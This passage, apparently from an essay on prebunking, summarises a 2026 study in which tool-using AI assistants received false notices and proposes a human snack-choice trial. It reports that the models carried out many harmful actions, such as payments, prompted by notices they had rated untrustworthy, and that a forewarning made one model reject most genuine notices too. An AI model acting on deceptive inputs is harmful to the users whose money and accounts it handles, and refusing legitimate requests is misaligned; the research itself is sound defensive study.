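Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation on language models themselves in *Beyond Belief*. Five models acted as assistants that could make payments, submit forms, send messages and change calendars. They received 196 false notices, each with a genuine counterpart. A simple forewarning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the models. Two prebunks that added misleading examples and refutations did no better than the forewarning.

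Refutations may still help people. McGuire's theory concerns people who feel that a belief is threatened and prepare to defend it, and the experiment did not test whether a model does anything similar. Kanaan and colleagues say they did not measure human belief, so their results are direct evidence only about the models. That evidence would matter if the shopper let an assistant order her groceries.

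The experiment suggests problems to look for in a human trial. The models carried out 27% to 99% of the harmful requests that came with notices they had rated untrustworthy. When the researchers stopped asking for a rating first, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, so asking had made the models more careful. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, the forewarning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7% but also cut correct responses to genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

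People may not behave in the same way, but the oat-bar trial can test this at little extra cost. Having a random half of the participants choose their snack before giving their second ratings would show whether stating a belief changes the choice. The alternatives to the oat bar should include a snack that received accurate praise. If the video makes people less likely to choose that snack too, it has discouraged them from following a good recommendation.
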